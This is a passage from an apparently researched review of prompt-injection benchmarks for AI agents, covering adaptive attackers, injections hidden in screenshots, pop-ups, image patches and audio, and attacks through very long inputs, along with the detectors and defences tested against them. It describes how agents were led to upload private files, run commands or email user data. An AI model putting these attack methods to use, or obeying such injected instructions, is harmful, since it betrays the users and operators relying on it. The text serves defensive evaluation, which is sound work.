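An adaptive benchmark can become outdated, just as a fixed one can. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports that three earlier automated attack methods succeeded at most 0.7% of the time on recent strong models. A developer who still used one of them could report an excellent adaptive score, and several years of such scores would not show whether defences had improved or the attack method had become outdated. Retesting older models with the newest attacker helps distinguish the two. With Argon attacking every Gemini model, the ARR at full budget rises from 1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66% for Argon, which is good evidence of real improvement.

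Other researchers often can't repeat these tests. Kurakin and colleagues write that almost no adaptive attackers can be reproduced, because most developers withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse, and they name only one open-source exception. The situation is somewhat better than they describe. Damianakis and Psounis ran three attackers with public code and released their own, though they found no public code for several others, including *ASPIRE* and the search by Nasr and colleagues. Google DeepMind's results rely on running Argon without safety classifiers, which outsiders can't do.

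Withholding a strong attack tool is reasonable, but it means a company's claim about its own model may rest on an attacker nobody else can inspect. Outside testers can use public models as attackers, but these may refuse to write injections, which Jain and colleagues list among the limits of their benchmark. A refusal by the attacker and a successful defence both lower the ASR, so testers should report them separately.

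Results can change even when the model names stay the same. In a scenario about a merchant in a game, Opus's attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in none of 5 battles in the main experiment and in 10 of 15 in a follow-up. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and Jain and colleagues warn that providers can change models and default settings over time.

Cost also limits sample sizes. A full test of AutoPI's catalogue method on AgentDojo took about 305,000 agent runs, over 300 times as many as a single fixed attack. Damianakis and Psounis used only 97 pairs of tasks and goals for Haiku 5.5 and left out the strongest frontier models because of the expense. Adaptive tests therefore tend to have more random error than fixed tests, though less bias.

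The scenarios are artificial, and their designers influence the percentages through the cases they choose. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's workspace suite because in 52.9% of its cases the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. That suite supplies most of the benchmark's cases, and including it lowered the ASR of Climbing the Hill on Qwen from 96.9% to 84.1%. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios, aiming for attackers to win 30% to 70% of battles when both sides used the same model. This makes the scenarios better at separating strong models from weak ones, but the average ASR then partly reflects how difficult the designers wanted the test to be.

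## Instructions hidden in images and audio

AgentDojo and most of the other benchmarks described so far deliver injections as text. Many agents now also take in screenshots, photographs and speech, and a score on text attacks does not show how well they resist injections in those forms. The clearest example is computer-use agents, which control a whole desktop by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) notes that injections in a web page's code do not work against agents that receive only the rendered page. Such an agent would get a perfect score on a benchmark made of these injections even if it had no defences.

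Defences have the same kind of gap. A text detector never receives words that appear only in an image, and a detector that works on screenshots doesn't receive the URL a button links to.

Some visual injections are readable text, in a pop-up or a picture, that anyone watching the screen would notice. Others are text that people overlook. In 2025 the browser company Brave demonstrated instructions in faint text in screenshots that the AI browser Comet processed, and the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated instructions that become visible only when a system shrinks the image. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites both, along with an experiment that put small or low-contrast instructions into medical images. A third kind is a wordless pattern of pixels or sound, optimised to make a particular model produce the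 output the attacker wants.

These differences affect which defences can work. Software can extract readable text from a picture and pass it to an ordinary text detector. A user supervising the agent on screen will miss faint text. An optimised pattern contains no text for a detector to read. Zhang and colleagues report a consistent result from WAInjectBench, a benchmark of detectors for web agents. Some detectors caught explicit instructions and visible alterations but largely failed when the instructions were not explicit or the alterations were imperceptible.

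### VPI-Bench and openly malicious pop-ups

VPI-Bench has 306 cases on imitations of five services. The user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, and the agent then meets a pop-up, chat message or email with visible instructions to do something else, such as upload a private file. Cao and colleagues assume that nobody is supervising the agent, since a person would usually notice these instructions. Three language models vote on whether the agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it completed it. Their votes matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions.

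The table gives the share of attacks that agents completed. Browser-use agents work only inside a web browser, while computer-use agents can also open local files and run commands.

| Model and type of agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer-use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
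| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser-use | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser-use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5, browser-use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The headline attack success rates, up to 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser-use agents, are the highest in the full table. The 51% comes from Sonnet 3.5 on one platform, Messenger, and matches 20 successes in 39 runs, or just 13 cases run three times each. The same agent completed only 4.4% of the attacks on the Amazon pages.

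Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates of computer-use agents to Anthropic's training and an extra layer of defence in its computer-use software. That may be part of the explanation, but the two kinds of agent faced different cases, and on Messenger Sonnet 3.7 did worse as a computer-use agent. The injected text was also in the pages' HTML, where a browser-use agent could read it as text, so the browser-use figures don't measure the effect of visual injection alone.

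Adding a warning to the system prompt lowered the ASR for some combinations of model and platform and raised it for others. The user's request mattered much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of email cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. An instruction to send something fits better with a task that already involves sending. VPI-Bench's email figures probably overstate the risk for a company whose agents only summarise emails, and may understate it for one whose agents mostly reply to them.

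### AdaptiveVPI and ordinary-looking pop-ups

The instructions in VPI-Bench openly state the malicious goal, which makes them easy to detect. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AdaptiveVPI, whose pages conceal the goal. Each page shows a familiar type of pop-up, either a human-verification check, a sign-in request or a permission request. Its button starts a download or opens a fake sign-in form or permission page, but the destination appears only in the HTML. The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three destinations into 180 pages for each of two types of agent, 360 in total.

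The pop-up fits the definition of prompt injection because it carries an instruction from a third party, and following it takes the agent away from the user's task. One could still object that it is phishing instead, and this matters when interpreting the results, because an honest website could show the same pop-up and a careful person might click on it.

Zhang and colleagues measure how far each attack gets:

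- *Diversion* means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- *Engagement* means that it clicks, types or otherwise acts on that page.
- *Compromise* means that it requests the file, types something into the sign-in form or grants the permission.

Engagement and compromise count only if they happen before the defence's first alarm. The download pages count only towards compromise because they have no attacker's page to visit. The compromise rate can therefore be higher than the engagement rate. All three measures are based on web addresses, the agent's actions and server logs, without a language model as judge.

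Recording each stage of an attack separately prevents some wrong conclusions. On the sign-in and permission pages, the undefended browser-use agent always reached the attacker's page, but 15.3% of runs ended there without any interaction. If a test recorded only compromise, readers might credit those failed attacks to whatever defence was running. With SnapGuard, a detector that analyses screenshots, the computer-use agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of runs, but SnapGuard stopped it every time before it did anything there.

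The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works but has no access to its weights. It has at most ten attempts per page to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance. The final version of the page is then tested in three new runs. The table shows compromise rates for some of the defences.

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pages | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed pages | Computer-use, adaptive |
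|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not reported | 92.0% | not reported |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Image classifier from WAInjectBench (detector) | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Warning from WASP (prompt wording) | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
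| In-Context Defense (prompt with worked examples) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Averaged over all the defences, adaptive attacks compromised the browser-use agent in 91.99% of runs and the computer-use agent in 91.87%. In the text-based retests, adaptation broke defences that had looked strong, but most of these defences had already failed against fixed pages. Averaging the published rows for those pages gives compromise rates of about 81% and 78%. The detectors from WAInjectBench raised no alarm on any fixed page, and the agents with warnings in their prompts were compromised at least as often as the undefended ones.

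Adaptation most affected the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard accounts for more than half of the total rise on the browser-use agent. On the computer-use agent, SnapGuard, DeAction and In-Context Defense together account for over four fifths of the rise.

SnapGuard's good score on the fixed pages was partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and the plain borders around the browser-use screenshots pushed most pages below the check's threshold. The alarms depended on how the test pages looked, and the adapted pages looked different.

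For the other detectors, the choice of fixed pages mattered more than adaptation. When Zhang and colleagues tested the defences on VPI-Bench's openly malicious pop-ups with the browser-use agent, SnapGuard, DeAction and both versions of WARD stopped every attack. On AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages, WARD-2B let through 87.0% of attacks, although it is designed to use the page's HTML as well as the screenshot. Adaptation did not raise any defence's ASR by that much. A developer who had tested WARD only on VPI-Bench would have reported an ASR of 0%, and a second fixed set with politer wording would have been enough to correct that figure.

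The agent in the main tests was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, which also wrote the adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues then tested two other fairly small models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, using only pages that had already worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs. Average compromise rates ranged from 84% to 95%. The 92% is therefore not an estimate for an agent built on a frontier model, and it is not an upper limit for Qwen.

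Adaptive attacks compromised the browser-use agent least often when it was defended by DeAction, but DeAction also raised many false alarms. On ordinary pages, half of them with a cookie banner, it interrupted 43 of 60 browser-use runs and 5 of 60 computer-use runs, while the detectors interrupted none.

### Detectors that recognise the packaging

Zhang and colleagues trained the detector WARD-2B on the new attacks, and the compromise rate fell to 0% for both types of agent. They then replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations. On these pages, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and to 76.7% for the browser-use agent. On harmless versions of VPI-Bench's pop-ups, it rose from zero to 45.6% and 42.1%, respectively.

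The detector had probably learned to recognise pop-ups more than malicious content. The 0% is also less impressive than it looks, because the retrained detector's comparison figures, 91.5% and 87.0%, are for the fixed pages, and Zhang and colleagues report no new adaptive search against it.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, June 2026) found the same weakness in a different kind of detector. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to flag an injection before the agent acts. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B on recorded web tasks and put a visible banner with malicious instructions on one screenshot per task.

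The probe had an AUC of 0.998. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues then kept the banner's position, font and colour and changed only what was in it:

| Content of the banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
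| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text, only a coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated gibberish from clean pages as well as it separated attacks from clean pages, but it could not distinguish attacks from gibberish, so it was mostly detecting the presence of a banner with text. The 0.718 may reflect some sensitivity to meaning, but Li and colleagues had only five harmless instructions for comparison. The test set also had only 20 tasks, and the 95% interval around 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647.

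Injections in the page text allowed an even simpler shortcut. The probe's AUC was 0.705 for one type of these injections and 0.771 for another. A classifier given four basic facts about each step, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored a perfect 1.000. A deployed system couldn't use that classifier because it has no clean version to compare with, but the result shows that a test can be solved without any information about whether the text is malicious.

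Li and colleagues did not measure whether the banners hijacked the agent, and they studied one model with one main set of tasks. But their control, which replaces the attack with harmless text of the same shape, takes little effort and would suit most detector benchmarks. If the detector still flags the harmless text, a high detection rate on the original test is poor evidence that it recognises attacks.

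### The same page in four forms

Some agents receive a web page as HTML, some as Markdown (a simplified text version), some as an accessibility tree (a structured outline made for screen readers) and some as a screenshot. Comparing detectors across agents is difficult because converting the page can remove or alter an injection. *BrowseSafe++* keeps the injection the same in all four forms.

The dataset consists of 38,675 pairs of pages, identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a production website that a deployed browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. This is a big improvement on invented attacks, but the sample is biased because pages became candidates only if the agent's own classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged them. The dataset will therefore contain few of the injections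 that escaped both.

The form of the page changed the ranking of the detectors. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 on HTML, while Gemini did best of the three on Markdown and the accessibility tree. Some attacks were also easier to catch in one form than in another. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text form, but 87.7% when an alarm on any of the three text forms counted as a catch.

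Some models did much worse on screenshots. The table uses F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Best F1 on a text form | F1 on screenshots | False alarm rate on screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.2 | 78.7 | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.4 | 37.5 | 6.7% |
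| BrowseSafe-Guard (separate text and screenshot models) | 98.3 | 93.3 | 6.1% |

GPT-5.4 nano would look like a better detector than Haiku in a test that used only text, but a far worse one in a test that used screenshots. Larger models had problems even on text. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models, about 91, but flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard leads, but its developers trained it on 29,500 pairs from the same collection that supplied the test, so its score covers only familiar kinds of attack. Pairing the pages stops it from relying on differences in topic or layout, which is a strength of the design. However, the control page omits the injection without putting harmless text of the same style in its place, the comparison that exposed the probe's weakness.

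In 24.4% of pairs, the injection shares no language with the page, and most of these are English injections on non-English pages. A detector can catch them by flagging sentences in a different language from the page, but it might then miss an injection in the page's own language or flag a harmless English quotation.

The screenshot test in *BrowseSafe++* is also narrow, because the benchmark keeps an injection only if it appears in all four forms of the page. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes text that exists only inside a picture and patterns with no text at all. A good screenshot score is therefore evidence only about readable web text shown as an image.

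A company also can't assume that a model which is good at recognising attacks will ignore them while it is working. Fifteen models classified the pages and, in a separate run, carried out the user's task on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection when asked to look for one. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

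Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the benchmark's other results without comparing the success criteria. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only about 2% of tasks, based on a program that checked whether the attacker's specific goal had been met. In the detection comparison, a language model judged whether the agent's response or tool calls had followed the injection. The tasks also differed, but a gap this large suggests that the judge counted as successes many cases in which the attacker gained little.

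The attacker's goal also affects how often adapted attacks succeed. Against GPT-5.5, they succeeded in 81% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to influence the answer, and in 29% where the attacker wanted to change something, such as a file or message. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 41% and 8%. The overall success rates, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Sonnet 5, therefore depend on the mix of goals. For an agent that only reads and reports, the 81% and 41% figures are more relevant.

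### Optimised patterns and the end of the chain

Images with no readable instruction are the hardest case for a text detector, but making one work against a complete agent is much harder than getting a model to produce the wrong words. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by placing an optimised image patch on web pages that computer-use agents visited during harmless tasks. The attacker wanted the agent to open a terminal and run a command, such as copying a private key or stopping a service. The 600 cases combined fifteen attacker goals, two websites, four user tasks and five models.

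| Model | Produced the target text | Software accepted it as the intended action | Attack achieved its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS was the only one of the five models on which no attack succeeded end to end, but a benchmark that scored only the model's output would rank it as the most vulnerable. More than half of all successful attacks were on Qwen3.5-4B, and leaving it out would reduce the overall end-to-end success rate from 20.3% to about 11%.

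The low rates are not evidence of good security, because Liu, Sun and colleagues found that agents issued malformed commands, clicked in the wrong place or kept inspecting the page without acting. UI-TARS often misclicked or repeated the same action. Cao and colleagues had also found it susceptible to attacks but not capable enough to complete them. A more competent agent with the same visual weakness could well turn more of the 84.5% into real damage.

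Each patch was trained on the weights of the model it would attack, so the results apply to attackers with white-box access and are weak evidence about commercial models with secret weights. The patch also depended on its exact position on the page. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the original position but in none of the 96 trials at eight shifted positions, so ordinary differences in screen size could stop it. Random patches also failed. An attacker who writes a convincing pop-up avoids these difficulties, so readable instructions are probably the more pressing threat for now.

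### Voice agents and recordings

Evidence about audio is thinner than evidence about images. In April 2026, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified only one earlier study of indirect prompt injection against audio-language models, which tried a few proof-of-concept cases on two models. Much of the other research concerned jailbreaks.

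Chen and colleagues altered recordings so that they still sounded natural but hijacked the model. The recording might be a meeting, a song or a clip from a web page, and the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask about it. Across 13 audio-language models and six kinds of misbehaviour, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests that the attack had not been prepared for. The attacks require access to the model's architecture and weights, so these figures are comparable to those for the image patches, but not to those for black-box attacks on a commercial service.

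The restriction is weaker than it appears because some companies publish the weights of models closely related to their commercial ones. Chen and colleagues prepared recordings on their own computers and used them to make commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take unauthorised actions, including emailing user information. They demonstrated the attack on three agents but did not estimate how often such attacks transfer.

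Audio instructions can reach a model without being played aloud, through uploaded files, online meetings or media that an agent fetches by itself. A voice assistant on a phone can also pick up instructions played in the room. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who play an instruction while the user is speaking. Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, has 2,160 attack recordings in ten styles. Some are outside human hearing, some are audible but unintelligible, and some are speech that the user is unlikely to understand, such as a foreign language.

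Across 11 models, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 49.37% and ranged from 26.95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69.10% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's low ASR is probably due more to poor audio comprehension than to good security, because it completed only 42% of the user's requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These averages combine styles whose attack success rates across all models ranged from 5.8% to 81.6%. An attacker would choose a style that works, and the best one against Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 92% of cases. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain, because a language model judged whether the agent, using simulated tools, had followed the attacker's instructions.

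The main results come from digitally mixed sound, but some attacks also worked when played aloud in a room. With the loudspeaker half a metre away, the mean attack success rate was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. Success also generally declined with distance. In a small test of foreign-language attacks on three further models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, the attacks worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. One model resisted at 3 metres but not at 4 or 5, so the results are too few and too erratic to establish a safe distance.

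Liu, Li and colleagues then attacked a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while 20 volunteers from their own laboratory used it. In 600 trials, the volunteers rarely noticed the sounds outside human hearing, and the phone carried out the attacker's instruction about 60% of the time. The volunteers noticed the other styles more often but often did not understand foreign or dialect speech. The inaudible attacks required specialised laboratory equipment, and all the trials used one model of phone, so the results show that the attack is possible in a real room but not how common or reliable it would be elsewhere.

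Prompt wording is an obvious first defence for voice too. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) includes a system prompt that tells the model to ignore competing speech and, if the audio contains several instructions, to follow the one that seems most coherent and relevant. That rule doesn't depend on who is speaking, so it gives no protection when the attacker's instruction sounds more relevant than the user's.

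The defence in *Piggybacking on Perception* depends on who is speaking. It separates overlapping voices, checks whether they belong to different people and blocks the request if the second voice contains meaningful speech. This reduced the average attack success rate across the ten attack styles from about 49% to 14%. The false alarm rate was at most 1.5% with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but it was 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room with several people talking. The meeting-room result matters because offices are one of the places where people would want to use such an assistant.

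The fall to 14% was measured on a fixed attack set. Liu, Li and colleagues expect the defence to be less reliable against an attacker who replays or clones the user's voice, and they leave testing that to future work.

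## Very long inputs and context-window overflow

Benchmark inputs also differ from real ones in length. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that most prompt-injection benchmarks use inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens. A single academic paper can exceed 10,000. A model's context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can take in at once. People use "overflow" for several problems with long inputs, some of which arise well below that limit. These problems have different causes, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

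### Four problems with long inputs

Literal overflow happens when an input is larger than the window and software cuts it to fit. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the system prompt, tool definitions, tool results, images and the model's own answer towards the window, as well as the user's message. AWS's *Context window overflow* describes the window as a queue in which each new token pushes out the oldest one. The system prompt usually comes first, so it would be dropped first, and the model would then read an attacker's text without the developer's rules.

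That description fits some applications better than it fits the models. Anthropic's API returns an error when an input is too long. OpenAI's does the same by default, but its reference page for programmers, *Module*, lists another setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation. Applications can also have smaller windows than the models they run on, so a model's advertised window is a poor guide to when an application starts cutting text. Android Authority criticised Google for not being clearer about this difference in its Gemini chat app.

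A long prompt can also leave too little room for the answer. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports a case from HackAPrompt, a contest in which entrants had to make a model output one exact phrase. ChatGPT often produced the phrase and then kept writing, which didn't count. One team added thousands of tokens to its prompt, leaving room in the context window for an answer of only five tokens. Leaderboard scores rose significantly, since successes on ChatGPT earned double points, which outweighed the penalty for long prompts. The extra text cut off the surplus words that would have failed the exact-match check, but didn't make the model more obedient.

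Current limits can rule this out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, which leaves exactly enough room for the longest answer the model may write, 128,000 tokens. (*BenchOverflow* (2026) uses "overflow" for nearly the opposite problem, in which a prompt makes a model write far too much.)

Even when the whole input fits in the context window, a model may follow its early instructions less reliably as the input grows. Anthropic calls the loss of accuracy and recall in long inputs "context rot", a problem that is not specific to security.

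Finally, a detector may inspect less text than the model reads. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* lists a 512-token window for its detector, while many current models accept about a million tokens.

Lost instructions, answers squeezed for space and uninspected text are software faults, which a developer can find by counting tokens and fix without changing the model. Weaker adherence to early instructions is a property of the model, and a developer has to run attacks at different input lengths to measure it.

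### Longer documents in LongPIBench

In August 2026 Liu and colleagues published four test suites in which a model judges or summarises one long document. The documents are academic papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, and they range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each suite, and a second set contains real ones, such as rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker has a realistic goal, such as getting a review score of 8 or 9 out of 9 or getting a code change approved. The model has no tools and answers in a single call.

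The eight main models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and six small open-weight models, all tested without defences. The wording of the injection made a large difference, as it did on AgentDojo. On GPT-4.1, the strongest of the established templates had an average ASR of 33% across the four suites, while a text that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as the conference organisers, reached 83%. Liu and colleagues also tried the authority text on two newer models, and its ASR was 61% on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. With no attack, GPT-5.6 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 8% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 10%.

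The no-attack figures are necessary because a model may approve a document on its merits. GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes with no injection and 27% with the simplest one, so an ASR of 27% in that suite is no evidence of hijacking. The authority text for papers also makes the results harder to interpret because it contains false claims about the paper's merits. Some of the high scores may occur because the model treated those claims as true, not because it followed the injected instruction. Both outcomes are bad for a conference, but a defence that only separates instructions from data would not stop a model from accepting false claims.

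Liu and colleagues tested the effect of position on Llama 3.1 8B with the authority text:

| Suite | Near the start | Middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumés | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emails | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code | 53% | 85% | 87% |

They conclude that injections in the middle or at the end consistently work better than those at the start. The evidence is strong for code, but on résumés the attack always worked, regardless of position, and the difference for emails could be chance, since a 95% interval with 100 cases can extend almost ten points either way. Yi and colleagues had found that in their shorter documents, injections at the end worked better than those at the start or in the middle, but in these longer ones the middle worked about as well as the end.

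Liu and colleagues tested the effect of input length by changing how much of a paper the model received, while keeping the paper, the attack and the model the same. The full-paper row in their published table is identical to the averages over all four suites, so it isn't comparable with the rows for shorter versions. The table below replaces that row with their separate results for full papers.

| Defence | Abstract only | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
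|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Instructional (warning in the prompt) | 93% | 90% | 100% |
| Delimiters (markers around the document) | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Sandwich (request repeated after the document) | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| SecInfer (extra computation while answering) | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| PromptLocate (finds and deletes the injection) | 13% | 19% | 56% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B (model training) | 0% | 2% | 100% |

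Length had little effect on the undefended model, which the attack already hijacked over 90% of the time when the input was only an abstract. But longer inputs removed all the protection that MetaSecAlign had provided on short ones, and much of PromptLocate's. A developer who tested MetaSecAlign 8B only on abstracts would have reported a perfect score for a paper-reviewing system that fails on every full paper. Liu and colleagues warn that the 70B version may behave differently. They also can't tell whether the cause is the amount of harmless text or the changed positions of the injection and the trusted instructions.

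SecInfer's ASR was at most 1% on three older benchmarks but averaged 91% on LongPIBench. The new task or the new attack text is a more likely cause than document length, because ASR was already 92% on abstracts, which are short. Liu and colleagues say the comparison with older benchmarks uses the same established template throughout, but its LongPIBench figures match their averages for the stronger authority text. Some of the apparent effect of long documents is therefore probably due to more effective attack wording.

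There are other reasons to be cautious about small differences. The undefended attack success rate for emails is 70% in one set of results and 97% in another, though the model and attack are nominally the same. On real résumés, the attack worked in every case against MetaSecAlign but in only 42% of cases against the undefended model, a gap that is hard to explain by input length.

### Matched pairs in LC-Inj-SQuAD

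A benchmark can separate the effect of length from the effect of the chosen material by testing the same cases at two lengths. *MINE* does this with LC-Inj-SQuAD, published in November 2026. The benchmark starts from 900 short passages, each with a question. GPT-5.4-mini located the sentence containing the answer, then expanded the text before and after it into long encyclopaedic passages that don't give the answer away. The 694 cases that passed every check average 4,032 words, while earlier tests of this kind mostly used texts of 100 to 300 words.

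Each long context has a short version with the same question and answer sentence, and both are tested with the same types of attack. Because the questions match, a higher ASR on the long contexts cannot be explained by questions that are easier to hijack. The main remaining difference is length, although the added text is machine-written and may also differ in style from the original.

The table gives the ASR on short and long contexts, averaged over five fixed types of attack. The last column gives the share of questions that Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly on long contexts under attack.

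| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B | Correct answers, 70B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% | 29.9% |
| Reminder (tells the model to ignore instructions in the data) | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% | 20.4% |
| Instructional | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% | 27.6% |
| Spotlighting | 74.4% → 61.8% | 56.6% → 58.0% | 61.2% → 52.2% | 41.2% |
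| Sandwich | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% | 69.9% |
| RAGDefender (removes passages based on how similar they are to each other) | 83.1% → 87.0% | 52.3% → 81.0% | 68.7% → 66.1% | 23.4% |
| MELON | 45.7% → 21.1% | 14.2% → 11.5% | 15.7% → 12.1% | 22.7% |
| INDIRECT-PIA (trained detector that removes injections) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 72.1% |
| MINE | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% | 89.3% |

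These results don't support a general rule that longer inputs make attacks easier. The ASR fell in 13 of the 27 comparisons. It rose by more than about five points in only three, for Reminder, Instructional and RAGDefender, all on Llama 3.1 70B. *MINE* attributes the rises for the two warnings, Reminder and Instructional, to their being diluted in the longer text. That is plausible for this model, where the warnings helped on short contexts but didn't on long ones. On Qwen3 30B, however, the Instructional warning reduced the ASR by about 12 points on short contexts and 14 on long ones. A company that relies on such a warning would have to test it on the model it uses.

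A low ASR on long contexts can also hide a loss of utility. INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack, but when the injection imitated a natural change of topic, the three models answered only 20% to 26% of the questions correctly. MELON also had a low ASR, but it led to fewer correct answers than using no defence.

MINE looks best in the table, but its designers built the benchmark, and the fixed attacks suit a filter that selects passages by relevance, because they ask for something unrelated to the question. The designers also let the filter keep 40 passages from each long context instead of 5. Their adaptive attack worked better against MINE on long contexts, and MINE's correct answers under that attack fell with length from 85% to 65%. Sandwich's attack success rate on Llama 3.1 70B fell slightly with length under fixed attacks, from 29% to 25%, but rose from 16% to 40% under the adaptive attack.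 A defence can therefore hold up against fixed attacks on long inputs and still be weaker on them against an attacker who adapts.

### How the tests compare with current windows

Neither benchmark's inputs are very long by current standards. The contexts in LC-Inj-SQuAD average 4,927 tokens, and the longest has 5,837. Anthropic lists context windows of one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and many other models, so an average LC-Inj-SQuAD context would fill about 0.5% of the window. Even a LongPIBench document of 50,000 tokens would fill 5%.

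The gap matters most for agents, which add every tool result to the same window and can accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens during a long task. Both benchmarks give the model one document at a time. MetaSecAlign's failure somewhere between a few sections and a full paper is a good reason to worry about longer inputs, but the results from LC-Inj-SQuAD are too mixed to justify extrapolating from it. Neither benchmark is meant to fill the window, so neither tests what happens when software cuts text to make it fit.

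### Limits, protected instructions and full inspection

Limiting input length is the simplest mitigation. Schulhoff and colleagues note that successful prompts are often very long and that others had already suggested such limits as a defence. AWS recommends enforcing them with ordinary code, not with a prompt. The code should count the system prompt, retrieved documents, the user's text and the expected answer, and reject a request that doesn't fit.

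Such a limit prevents instructions from being lost and leaves enough room for answers, but it does much less against injections, because they can be short. LongPIBench's authority text for papers, for example, is a single paragraph. A limit strict enough to keep inputs within the lengths where MetaSecAlign 8B worked would also exclude the full papers that the reviewing system is meant to review.

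Developers can also protect the system instructions from being cut. The safest choice is to refuse oversized input, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do by default. If a conversation has to continue, the software should cut other text instead. In *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user infers from a setting's wording that OpenAI's voice interface trims old conversation but keeps the system message. A developer would need to check this.

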